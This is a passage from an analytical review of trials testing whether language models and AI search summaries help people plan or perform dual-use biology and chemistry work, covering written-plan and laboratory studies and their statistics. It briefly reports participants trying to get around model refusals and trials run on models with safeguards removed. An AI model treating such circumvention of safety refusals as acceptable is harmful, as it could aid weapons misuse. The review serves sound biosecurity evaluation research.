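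These judgements do not isolate the effect of summaries, because OpenAI built the product on an early version of o3, which could also run code and draw on its training. A good answer to a biology question may therefore not have come from the web. Repeating the questions with browsing switched off would show how much the retrieved pages contributed, but not how well a person would have done with a list of links.

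Experts and novices would probably also benefit in different ways. An expert can use a long report as a reading list and discard the bad parts, while a novice has to trust it. The results from cars and medicine suggest that untrained people trust too readily and choose poorly among suggestions, so a test that grades only the report is likely to predict the expert's gain better than the novice's.

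Five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as combining deep research with the ability to operate a browser and run code. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reports that the company treated this system as having "high" capability in biology and chemistry because it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took this precaution for a more capable system with more tools, so it is not evidence that longer or better summaries had reached that level.

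### The comparison on a dual-use task

None of the studies described here used a dual-use task to compare people given links with people given a summary of the same pages. Melumad and Yun held the pages constant, but they used a harmless topic and assessed the advice participants wrote. The trials on dual-use biology, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, gave participants chatbots rather than just summaries.

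Researchers could design a closer match without hazardous material by choosing a demanding procedure with a harmless organism, described across several technical papers that partly disagree. One group would get the papers, a second would get a summary of them, and a third would get both. Specialists would grade each person's written plan without knowing which group it came from. A fixed working time would prevent the summary group from stopping early, as people may have done in the garden experiments. To include the work of finding pages, the researchers could add a group that started with only a search engine.

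The number of participants needed would depend on how hard the task was. Suppose 20% of people succeed with the papers and 30% with the summary. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 290 people in each group. If the task is so hard that the rates are 2% and 4%, it needs about 1,140 in each group, or 2,280 in total, which is more than Melumad and Yun had in their second experiment. Trials with difficult tasks are the most relevant because they resemble the real problem more closely, but they are also the most likely to have too few participants.

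A summariser would still draw on its training as well as the papers. A model like the filtered ones in *Deep Ignorance* could help with this problem. If the researchers removed everything about the chosen procedure from the model's training data and then had it summarise the papers, its summaries could not contain remembered details of that procedure. Any gain over the papers alone would then have to come from selecting, explaining and combining their contents.

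## Trials of written plans and test questions

The earliest test of chatbots on a dual-use task was a classroom exercise that Emily Soice and colleagues ran in 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, chatbots gave relevant dual-use information to about three groups of non-scientists. The exercise had no search-only group, and nobody repeated it with a search engine, so it shows that chatbots would supply such information but not that they helped participants more than a search engine would have.

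Most later trials included a search-only group. Participants wrote a plan, which nobody carried out, or answered questions, and their work was graded by experts or against an answer key.

### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared teams of three researchers who played attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model from summer 2023, a different one for each team. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. Four biology experts and four security experts then discussed the 12 plans and rated their feasibility from 1 to 9.

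The four plans written with the internet alone received an average rating of 3.52, and the eight written with a model averaged 3.30. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory rating.

Twelve teams are too few to establish Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that these models could not assist in planning a biological attack. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores puts the effect of a model between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit. One of the four search-only teams also spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario, and in such a small group one odd plan changes the average a lot.

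A team's makeup seems to have mattered more than its tools. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third had no background in biology but was very experienced with language models, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Its score is probably a little inflated, because only four experts rated its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

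Mouton and colleagues attribute this team's success in biology mainly to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model. If they are right, people without biological training could make good use of the literature, but most teams didn't. This is some evidence that reading the literature is a barrier, though it comes from one team.

The other major criticism is that the models still had their safeguards. One of the two refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. One team using it said that it "just saves time" and had nothing that was not in the literature. Teams with the other model got more answers but lost time checking them. The trial therefore can't show how the same models would have compared with web search without refusals.

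### OpenAI's 100 participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which people worked alone. Fifty had a PhD in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Everyone did five research tasks written by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

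Graders who did not know which tools a person had used scored the answers from 1 to 10. With the model, experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. The model did not save time, as each task took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without it.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Without a correction, a researcher who ran 20 tests on data with no real effects would, on average, get one significant result. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also points out that the usual statistical rules are meant to prevent false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a danger may be far worse. The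 lack of significance is therefore weak reassurance, especially since OpenAI says that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

Writing style could explain part of the gain in completeness. Language models write long answers, while people who search don't always write down every detail they find. Someone who read the right page and noted half of it would score lower than someone who pasted in a model's full reply, even if both understood the subject equally well.

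The expert and student results are hard to compare because OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but gave the students the ordinary version. Some students spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of student conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of expert conversations. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions or because the model rarely refused them. The students were also a poor stand-in for undergraduates, with a median age of 25 and more education than OpenAI had expected.

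GPT-4 could not browse the web in this trial, so the result has no direct bearing on search summaries.

However, the trial produced some evidence about ordinary search. After reviewing the participants' queries, OpenAI reported that detailed information was easier to find than it had anticipated, and that online sources held more dangerous content than it had realised. It inferred that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information. This comes closer to an audit of search results than anything from before chatbots. But OpenAI presents it as an impression, not a count, all the participants had studied some biology, and the company has an interest in concluding that the web already contains what its product might provide.

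### Anthropic's trials, from Claude Opus 4 onwards

By 2025 the models were much stronger, and Anthropic reported large gains in a trial that gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute reviewed seven AI developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently counted only recent models, since OpenAI had run its own trial in 2024.

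People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the search-only control group, and those who used the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of trials. These are ratios of average scores, not of the number of people who succeeded. If the rubric had a fixed maximum, a ratio of 2.53 means the control group averaged less than 40% of the marks, since nobody can score more than 100%.

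The groups were very small. In a group of nine, one person who scores 45 percentage points above the rest raises the average by five points. A ratio as large as 2.53 probably reflects a real difference, but another nine people could easily have produced a different ratio.

The plans improved in quality as well as in score. AI for Less Suffering, a site that collects quotations from research, quotes Anthropic as writing that participants with Claude 4 models produced plans with "substantially fewer critical failures" than the control group. But according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic found that both models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

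Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that tests like these are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, partly because the tests may leave out important physical obstacles. Epoch AI still considers Anthropic largely justified in tightening its precautions, since the tests made the danger plausible. These positions are consistent because a company can reasonably act on a risk it has not proved.

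Anthropic's later trials used specialists instead of contractors. In a trial for its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhD-level training worked on a virology task, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The smaller ratio does not mean the newer model was less helpful, because the task was different and specialists should do better than contractors with search alone, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

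In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report, gives average virology scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the strongest version of the model. The ratio between these scores is uncertain, because another published figure for Anthropic's internet-only group is 0.37. The participants again had PhD-level training, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

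According to *Section 2*, plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Claude Opus 4.6. A single critical failure is enough to ruin a plan. If failures were spread randomly across plans, an average of 6.6 would leave about one plan in 735 with none, and an average of 4.3 about one in 74. Real failures aren't random, since a person who misunderstands one step will probably misunderstand others, so these shares are only illustrative. But they show that a seemingly modest drop in the average can make plans with no critical failures ten times as common, even though the average plan still has several. A trial with a few dozen people would probably not detect this.

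According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with a basic technical background. The company now focuses on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Its position on novices is a cautious assumption, and its published trials with non-specialists remain few and small. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

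### Novices with test questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on questions from eight sets of difficult biology problems. The novices answered either with several language models or with web search alone. Most of the problems had fixed answers, so the results depend less on a grader's opinion than scores for written plans do.

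The study had two groups of participants. Ten people without a scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The results for six of the eight sets come from these ten people. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks, normally one task each under one condition. Having the same people work with and without models removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but ten people can still be unrepresentative, and some participants had experience in testing language models.

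The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios, not ratios of success rates. The adjusted success rates were about 5% with search and over 17% with models, so the chance of a correct answer was about three and a half times as high with models, a gain of about 12 or 13 percentage points. This is consistent with the odds ratio, since a 5% rate means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of about 18%. With the same starting rate of 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27%.

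This is still a large effect, and people with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On questions about practical problems in virology, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the search-only participants. Participants recorded their best answer every half hour, and over time the scores with models tended to rise while the scores with search alone hardly moved. Many of the novices seem to have been stuck on problems that more searching did not solve.

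The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave participants the main published paper they needed. Participants with only search scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect that providing the paper made the task about interpreting literature rather than finding it. If so, much of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from finding the right material, which is what an AI search system is for.

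The result has other explanations. Only about 15 people did this task, the models did not have the paper unless they found it themselves, and some models refused to help. The researchers had also left a required part out of the instructions. The result justifies a proper experiment, but it is weak evidence by itself.

Participants with models could also use Google's Gemini Deep Research once an hour, and did so in 37.5% of their tasks. The study therefore tested search summaries more than OpenAI's trial did, though alongside everything else participants used. Comparing tasks with and without Deep Research would not isolate its effect, because participants chose when to use it and may have saved it for the hardest questions. When asked what had helped most, they chose explanations of concepts (35%) more often than retrieval of information (25%).

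Two of the study's other claims are less secure. The first is that novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had no models and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the main written sets. The experts might have done better with as much time.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting around safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. A language model produced this figure by searching participants' notes for complaints. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence that no refusal occurred, and many exam-style questions would not trigger a refusal. The coding also wrongly marked 22% of search-only participants as having met a refusal from a language model, although they had no model to use.

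The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. The novices were also overconfident. On answers they were completely sure of, participants with models scored about 45% and search-only participants scored about 35%. A novice who can't tell which parts of a plan are wrong would have a serious problem in a project where every step has to work.

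### Amazon's trial in chemistry and biology

Nearly all the trials so far concern biology. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran by far the largest trial of written plans, which is also the main source of controlled evidence on chemistry. They report both 527 "red teams" and 527 participants. Each team appears to have been one person, since the instructions describe individuals writing in the first person with a facilitator's help. The group sizes in their results add up to 531, but the difference is too small to matter.

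The trial tested whether a language model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one they had already written. On the first day, participants had six hours to write a plan, some with an unreleased language model and others with an ordinary search engine. About half of the search group came back for a second day, when they had four hours to revise their own plans with the model. In chemistry, 45 people started with the model and 92 with search, and 45 of the search group returned. In biology, 49 started with the model and 90 with search, and 45 of the search group returned.

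Listing the steps of a plan and finding mistakes in a draft are different kinds of help, and a model could provide one without the other. An AI search summary would presumably do more for someone who doesn't know the steps than for someone who already has a draft.

Experts then graded every plan without knowing how its writer had worked. Two judged the science and two judged operational matters, such as whether the police would intervene, and more joined in when the scores were far apart. Gupta and colleagues removed phrases that revealed the use of a model. They also told the technical graders not to mark down a plan for using short bullet points if it covered the steps, which should have reduced the advantage that long answers may have had in OpenAI's trial. The graders may still sometimes have guessed from the style which plans were written with a model, since Scale AI and SecureBio found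 that such answers were longer and had more step-by-step lists.

### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" in advance. At least one measure of a plan's quality had to improve by a statistically significant amount after a Bonferroni correction, and by at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points for an estimated chance of success. The same measure had to meet both criteria twice, once for writing a plan and once for revising one.

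By this rule, the model gave no material uplift in chemistry or biology. It exceeded the limits only for radiological plans, and no longer did so after further training and new filters. In chemistry, revising plans with the model improved their operational side, but neither writing nor revising with it improved the technical side. Of the four fields, biology showed the least sign of uplift.

The results for plans written or revised with the model can be compared with past cases, because Gupta and colleagues also counted chemical and biological plots separately in the POICN database.

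| | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift by the rule | No | No |
| Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% |
| Average chance of delivering the weapon, technical experts | 11% | 7% |
| The same, operational experts | 23% | 25% |
| Known past plots that led to use of an agent | 55% of 387 | 26% of 89 |
| Average chance of mass casualties, technical experts | 11% | 2.6% |
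| Known past plots with 100 or more casualties | 3% | None |

In the historical rows, chemical plots reached use about twice as often as biological ones, as Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. Like the database's overall rate, these figures don't measure an attacker's chance of success, and they also leave out vague plots.

The first two rows look contradictory for chemistry. The model's instruction was often as good as an expert teacher's, yet plans written with the model were technically no better than those written with a search engine. People may have failed to turn good instruction into a good plan within six hours, much as Bean's participants failed to get the right diagnosis from models that could provide it. A less likely explanation is that chemistry is so well documented that search was enough. Technical experts gave plans written from scratch with the model an average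 chance of delivery of only 12%, and the search-only plans were probably not much better or worse, since the two groups did not differ significantly.

### What the rule could miss

The requirement of a ten-percentage-point gain is a serious weakness for tasks at which nearly everyone fails. If a model raised the average chance of success from 4% to 12%, the chance would triple, but the eight-point gain would not meet the requirement.

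This problem affected the biology results. Technical experts gave the plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if they had rated every search-only plan at zero, the difference would have been seven points, which is too small to count as uplift. Their estimates for mass casualties could not have shown uplift either, and these two measures are the closest to actual harm. Other measures, such as accuracy and completeness, start from higher scores and could have shown uplift, so the biology finding still has some value.

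A model could also give people substantial help in writing plans and still not count as dangerous under the rule, because it did not help them revise plans. But an attacker who has the model from the start doesn't need it to improve a plan made without it. In at least one of the four fields, Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions for writing and revising. They treat this as a reason to measure both, which is sensible, but it is also a reason not to require improvement in both before declaring a danger.

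The correction for multiple tests is reasonable, because the rule allows a result on any one measure to count as a finding, but with it the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain. Chemistry has about 29 measures, counting each one separately for each stage of the plan. If the correction covers them all, a result has to reach a significance level of about 0.17% instead of 5%. With groups of 45 and 92, a difference would then have to be about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much the plans vary) for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Without the correction, a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations would be enough for the same chance.

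Averages also hide large effects on a few people. If a model made one participant in 45 highly capable and did nothing for the rest, the group's average would hardly change, even though that participant is the one to worry about. This matters more to a government worried about the few who might succeed than to a company that wants to know how a typical user would fare.

The design could also have exaggerated uplift. No search-only group worked on the second day, so nobody knows how much people would have improved their plans with a search engine and four more hours. The operational gain in chemistry might come from the extra time alone. In both fields, operational experts gave revised plans a higher chance of delivery than plans written with the model in a single day (28% against 17% in chemistry, and 29% against 21% in biology), while technical experts saw almost no difference. Either the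 model or a second day spent thinking about practical matters could explain that pattern.

It is also unclear whether the people using the model had a search engine. Gupta and colleagues write that those without the model got a search engine "instead", which suggests that the model group may not have had one. A real attacker would have both. If the model group had no search engine, the trial compared the model against a search engine, and could have understated what a person gains by using both.

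Exceeding the limit in one of the study's supplementary tests is not strong evidence of danger either. In chemistry, the estimated chance of mass casualties was 11%, above a 3% limit based on past plots. But the technical experts gave almost the same odds for delivering the weapon as for causing at least 100 casualties. Of the 214 known chemical plots that led to use, only 11, or about 5%, caused that many. The comparison is uneven because the scenarios aimed at mass casualties, whereas many past plotters wanted less. Still, the high estimate may be due more to the graders' assumptions than to the model.

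### Different controls, different questions

Results in these trials range from a slight disadvantage to scores two and a half times as high. Newer models explain part of the range, but the trials also differed in what they compared.

| Trial | Search-only group | Model's refusals | Time | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | English-language web, no dark web or print | On | Up to 80 hours per person | Eight experts, after discussion |
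| OpenAI | Web, with AI search summaries banned | Off for experts, on for students | One session of up to 5 hours | Outside experts with a rubric |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Basic internet resources | Off | Up to 2 days | Deloitte, with a rubric |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Web, with AI Overviews avoided | On | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Mostly fixed answers |
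| Gupta and colleagues | Traditional search engine | Not stated | 6 hours, plus 4 to revise | Four to six experts per plan |

OpenAI and the Scale AI and SecureBio team explicitly barred their search-only participants from using AI search summaries. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone who used a language model, including those built into search engines, and had someone watch the experts' screens. Scale AI and SecureBio told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without an AI Overview. For compliance, they relied mainly on hourly pay, which gave participants little reason to cheat.

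Keeping the summaries out makes the comparison cleaner, but the search-only group then has the search engine of a few years ago rather than the one people now use by default. Such a trial tests whether models add anything to a list of links, while a trial that allows the summaries tests whether chatbots add anything to today's search. The difference between the two results would estimate what AI search summaries contribute. None of these trials measured it, since that would take a third group with the summaries but no chatbot.

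Refusals matter at least as much. RAND tested models with their safeguards and Anthropic tested models without them, so RAND's null result and Anthropic's large gain are not directly comparable, even apart from the two years of progress between the models.

The time limits could have skewed the result in either direction. A short session favours whichever tool produces text fastest, whereas the RAND teams had weeks to catch up by reading. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, however, novices with only a search engine barely improved with more hours, so extra time may help only people who already know enough to use it.

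Grading is the hardest part of these trials to compare. An answer key can't be used to tell whether a plan is good, and experts who judge plans have to guess how an untested plan would turn out. Their guesses depend on what they know. For the same biological plans written or revised with Amazon's model, the technical experts put the chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, and the operational experts put it at 25%.

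## Trials in the laboratory

In a laboratory trial, participants do the work themselves, and the cells or DNA they hand in either pass or fail a test. To keep the trials safe, researchers use harmless organisms for tasks that resemble the ones they worry about. Few trials have been run because they are slow and expensive, and two of the early ones had a total of 18 participants.

### Two small pilots

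Anthropic ran one of these pilots in 2024, with eight people. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes how some participants used a version of Claude while others had only the internet, and all attempted fairly basic laboratory procedures. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but there was little room for any, because everyone did surprisingly well on every task. The company took these results as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people believe. That is a fair conclusion for basic procedures, but the state programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied struggled with much harder work.

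*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They spent about three days trying to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers encouraged the second group to use the model's deep research mode, which makes this the laboratory trial closest to AI search.

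On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. If the model had made no difference, a lead as large as that on the first attempt would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which may have helped the search-only group catch up.

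Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small for statistical significance, and argue that researchers learn more from watching how people use a model. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, whose instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its replies were so detailed that people lost time looking for the part they needed. Someone reading a long AI report may therefore still have to do some of the sifting that a list of links would have required.

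### Active Site's trial

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 novices performed in 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. However, about four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many could probably read a biology textbook without much trouble.

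The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the search-only group and 77 to the model group. The search-only group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post on them. Filters blocked AI search summaries. The model group had the same resources plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Before the assignment, everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models.

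Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody linked them into a complete process. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

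| Task | Search-only group | Model group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers registered the outcome in the last row as their main one before the trial. Five people finished in the search-only group and four in the model group. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

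### Why the main result is so uncertain

Hong and colleagues had expected far more participants to succeed. From pilot tests, they assumed that about 19% of the search-only group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Only 6.6% of the search-only group completed them. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have nearly doubled the success rate to about 12%. Detecting such an effect reliably would have taken more than 300 people in each group.

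The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

To get a more precise answer, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the analysis's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. The estimated probability that models help at all is about 86%. These are reasonable best guesses, but they assume that results on one task are informative about the others, and models seem to have helped much more with growing cells than with assembling DNA.

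The evidence of uplift is strongest for growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group and 63% of the search-only group succeeded (p = 0.025). But the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, and did not correct for testing four tasks separately. The correction that OpenAI applied to its written trial would have set the significance threshold at 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

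The model group's lead in producing the virus comes partly from its lead in growing cells, because people could attempt the virus only after they had grown cells successfully. Of those who had, 26% of the model group and 21% of the search-only group produced the virus, a smaller relative gap than in the table.

### Progress short of success

Because so few people finished, the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the same pattern, but with the model group ahead at 16 of 17 steps.

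This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few people who start early and keep going can put their group ahead at every step. Treating the 22 steps as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. An analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached put the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The choice of steps also matters. On a stricter halfway mark for producing the virus, which the researchers had registered in advance, both groups scored 13%.

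Models still seem to have helped people get started and work faster. On average, the model group grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and its typical successful participant needed three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible if participants only ran out of time, but extra weeks would help much less if they stopped because neither they nor the model could work out the next step.

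### How participants used the information

The model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the search-only group, so models partly replaced searching. But when the researchers asked at the end what had helped them, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. An AI search summary can link to the video, but a written description leaves out much of what makes the video useful.

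The DNA task is the most informative about search, because participants had to work out which materials they needed before starting any lab work. People with models submitted their first requests sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as people without models. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This resembles the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which people with a language model chose quickly and often accepted its mistakes.

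Participants seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping, while the search-only group became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difference in opinion probably wasn't due to one group having a harder time.

Only the cell task had enough successes to test whether people who used models more were more likely to succeed. In that task, neither the amount of text they exchanged with models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding. Prior biology experience made no visible difference, though nobody had much of it.

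The published totals also suggest that the same people tended to succeed at different kinds of work. Of the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 26 completed the DNA task and 22 produced the virus. Nine did both, whereas about four would be expected to if success at the two tasks were unrelated. The numbers are small, but they support the idea that people who are good at working out what they need also tend to be good at lab work. If that is also true of attackers, summaries would add fewer capable ones than their effect on an average reader suggests.

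### Why models helped more on paper

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly. The same odds ratio in Active Site's trial would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 23%, or roughly 17 finishers in the model group instead of four. The top of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to only about 17%. Low statistical power can explain why the trial did not detect a modest benefit, but probably not the whole gap between written and laboratory results.

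The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, adds that laboratory work has shown such model-written procedures to be feasible, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion. The fivefold figure does not contradict Active Site's result, because it is about how many people could write a workable procedure, and Active Site measured how many could carry out the work.

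Transformer also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies. Their success alone doesn't show that a language model helped, since more than half of Active Site's search-only group grew human cells, a task many people had assumed a beginner could not learn without a mentor.

One likely reason for the gap is that tests supply the question, while a novice looking at a dish of dead cells in the laboratory has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in standard biology tests and use technical terms that a novice would not know. Someone who pastes such a question into a chatbot therefore benefits from the expert's vocabulary and sense of what matters. This could explain why untrained people gained so much from models in the written study and so little at the bench. It is also a reason for caution about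 AISI's finding that models are up to 90% better than experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. A model can diagnose a problem only from what the user reports, and the patients in the medical study by Bean and colleagues often left out symptoms.

Errors also matter more in the laboratory than on a test. A person who gets half the test questions right still scores 50%, but one wrong choice of material can make every later step of an experiment fail. A novice may then not know which step caused the failure.

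Physical skill is the explanation that best fits the history of weapons programmes, and the popularity of YouTube supports it, but the success rates fit it less well. Growing cells, the task people most associate with tacit knowledge, had by far the highest success rate of the core tasks and the clearest benefit from models. Assembling DNA also involves handwork, but it depends heavily on choosing and analysing sequences, which people can do on a computer. The pilot tests had suggested success rates of 59% with search and 86% with models, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%.

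*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the written study and Active Site's trial, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That may be true overall, but on the DNA task the models of 2025 made errors in knowledge and reasoning. Developers can probably fix such errors faster than they can teach people manual skills, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer errors when analysing sequences. The trial's null result could therefore become outdated sooner than if poor manual skill had been the only problem.

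### Forecasts and a repeat of the trial

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the search-only group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Experts on the subject had overestimated both beginners and models, just as the weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed had underestimated how much they knew.

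The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus raise their estimate of the risk less than fivefold, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain and other causes of outbreaks would be unaffected.

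By October 2026, apparently nobody had published such a repeat, or any laboratory trial comparing trained people with and without models. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote Active Site's study, gives some of the reasons in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether cheaper written tests still predict what people can do.

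Righetti also cautions that a trial may understate how much a model could help a determined user. Some participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. But the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included the ones they needed, and they did not have to hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one process.

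A trial with trained participants would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and researchers would have to decide what counts as success in original research, which follows no established procedure. But it could test Chan and colleagues' suggestion that partly trained people benefit more than novices. *From Protocol to Pipette* identifies another untested case, in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. This would remove most of the need for manual skill, but it would also involve other people, who might notice what the novice was trying to do.

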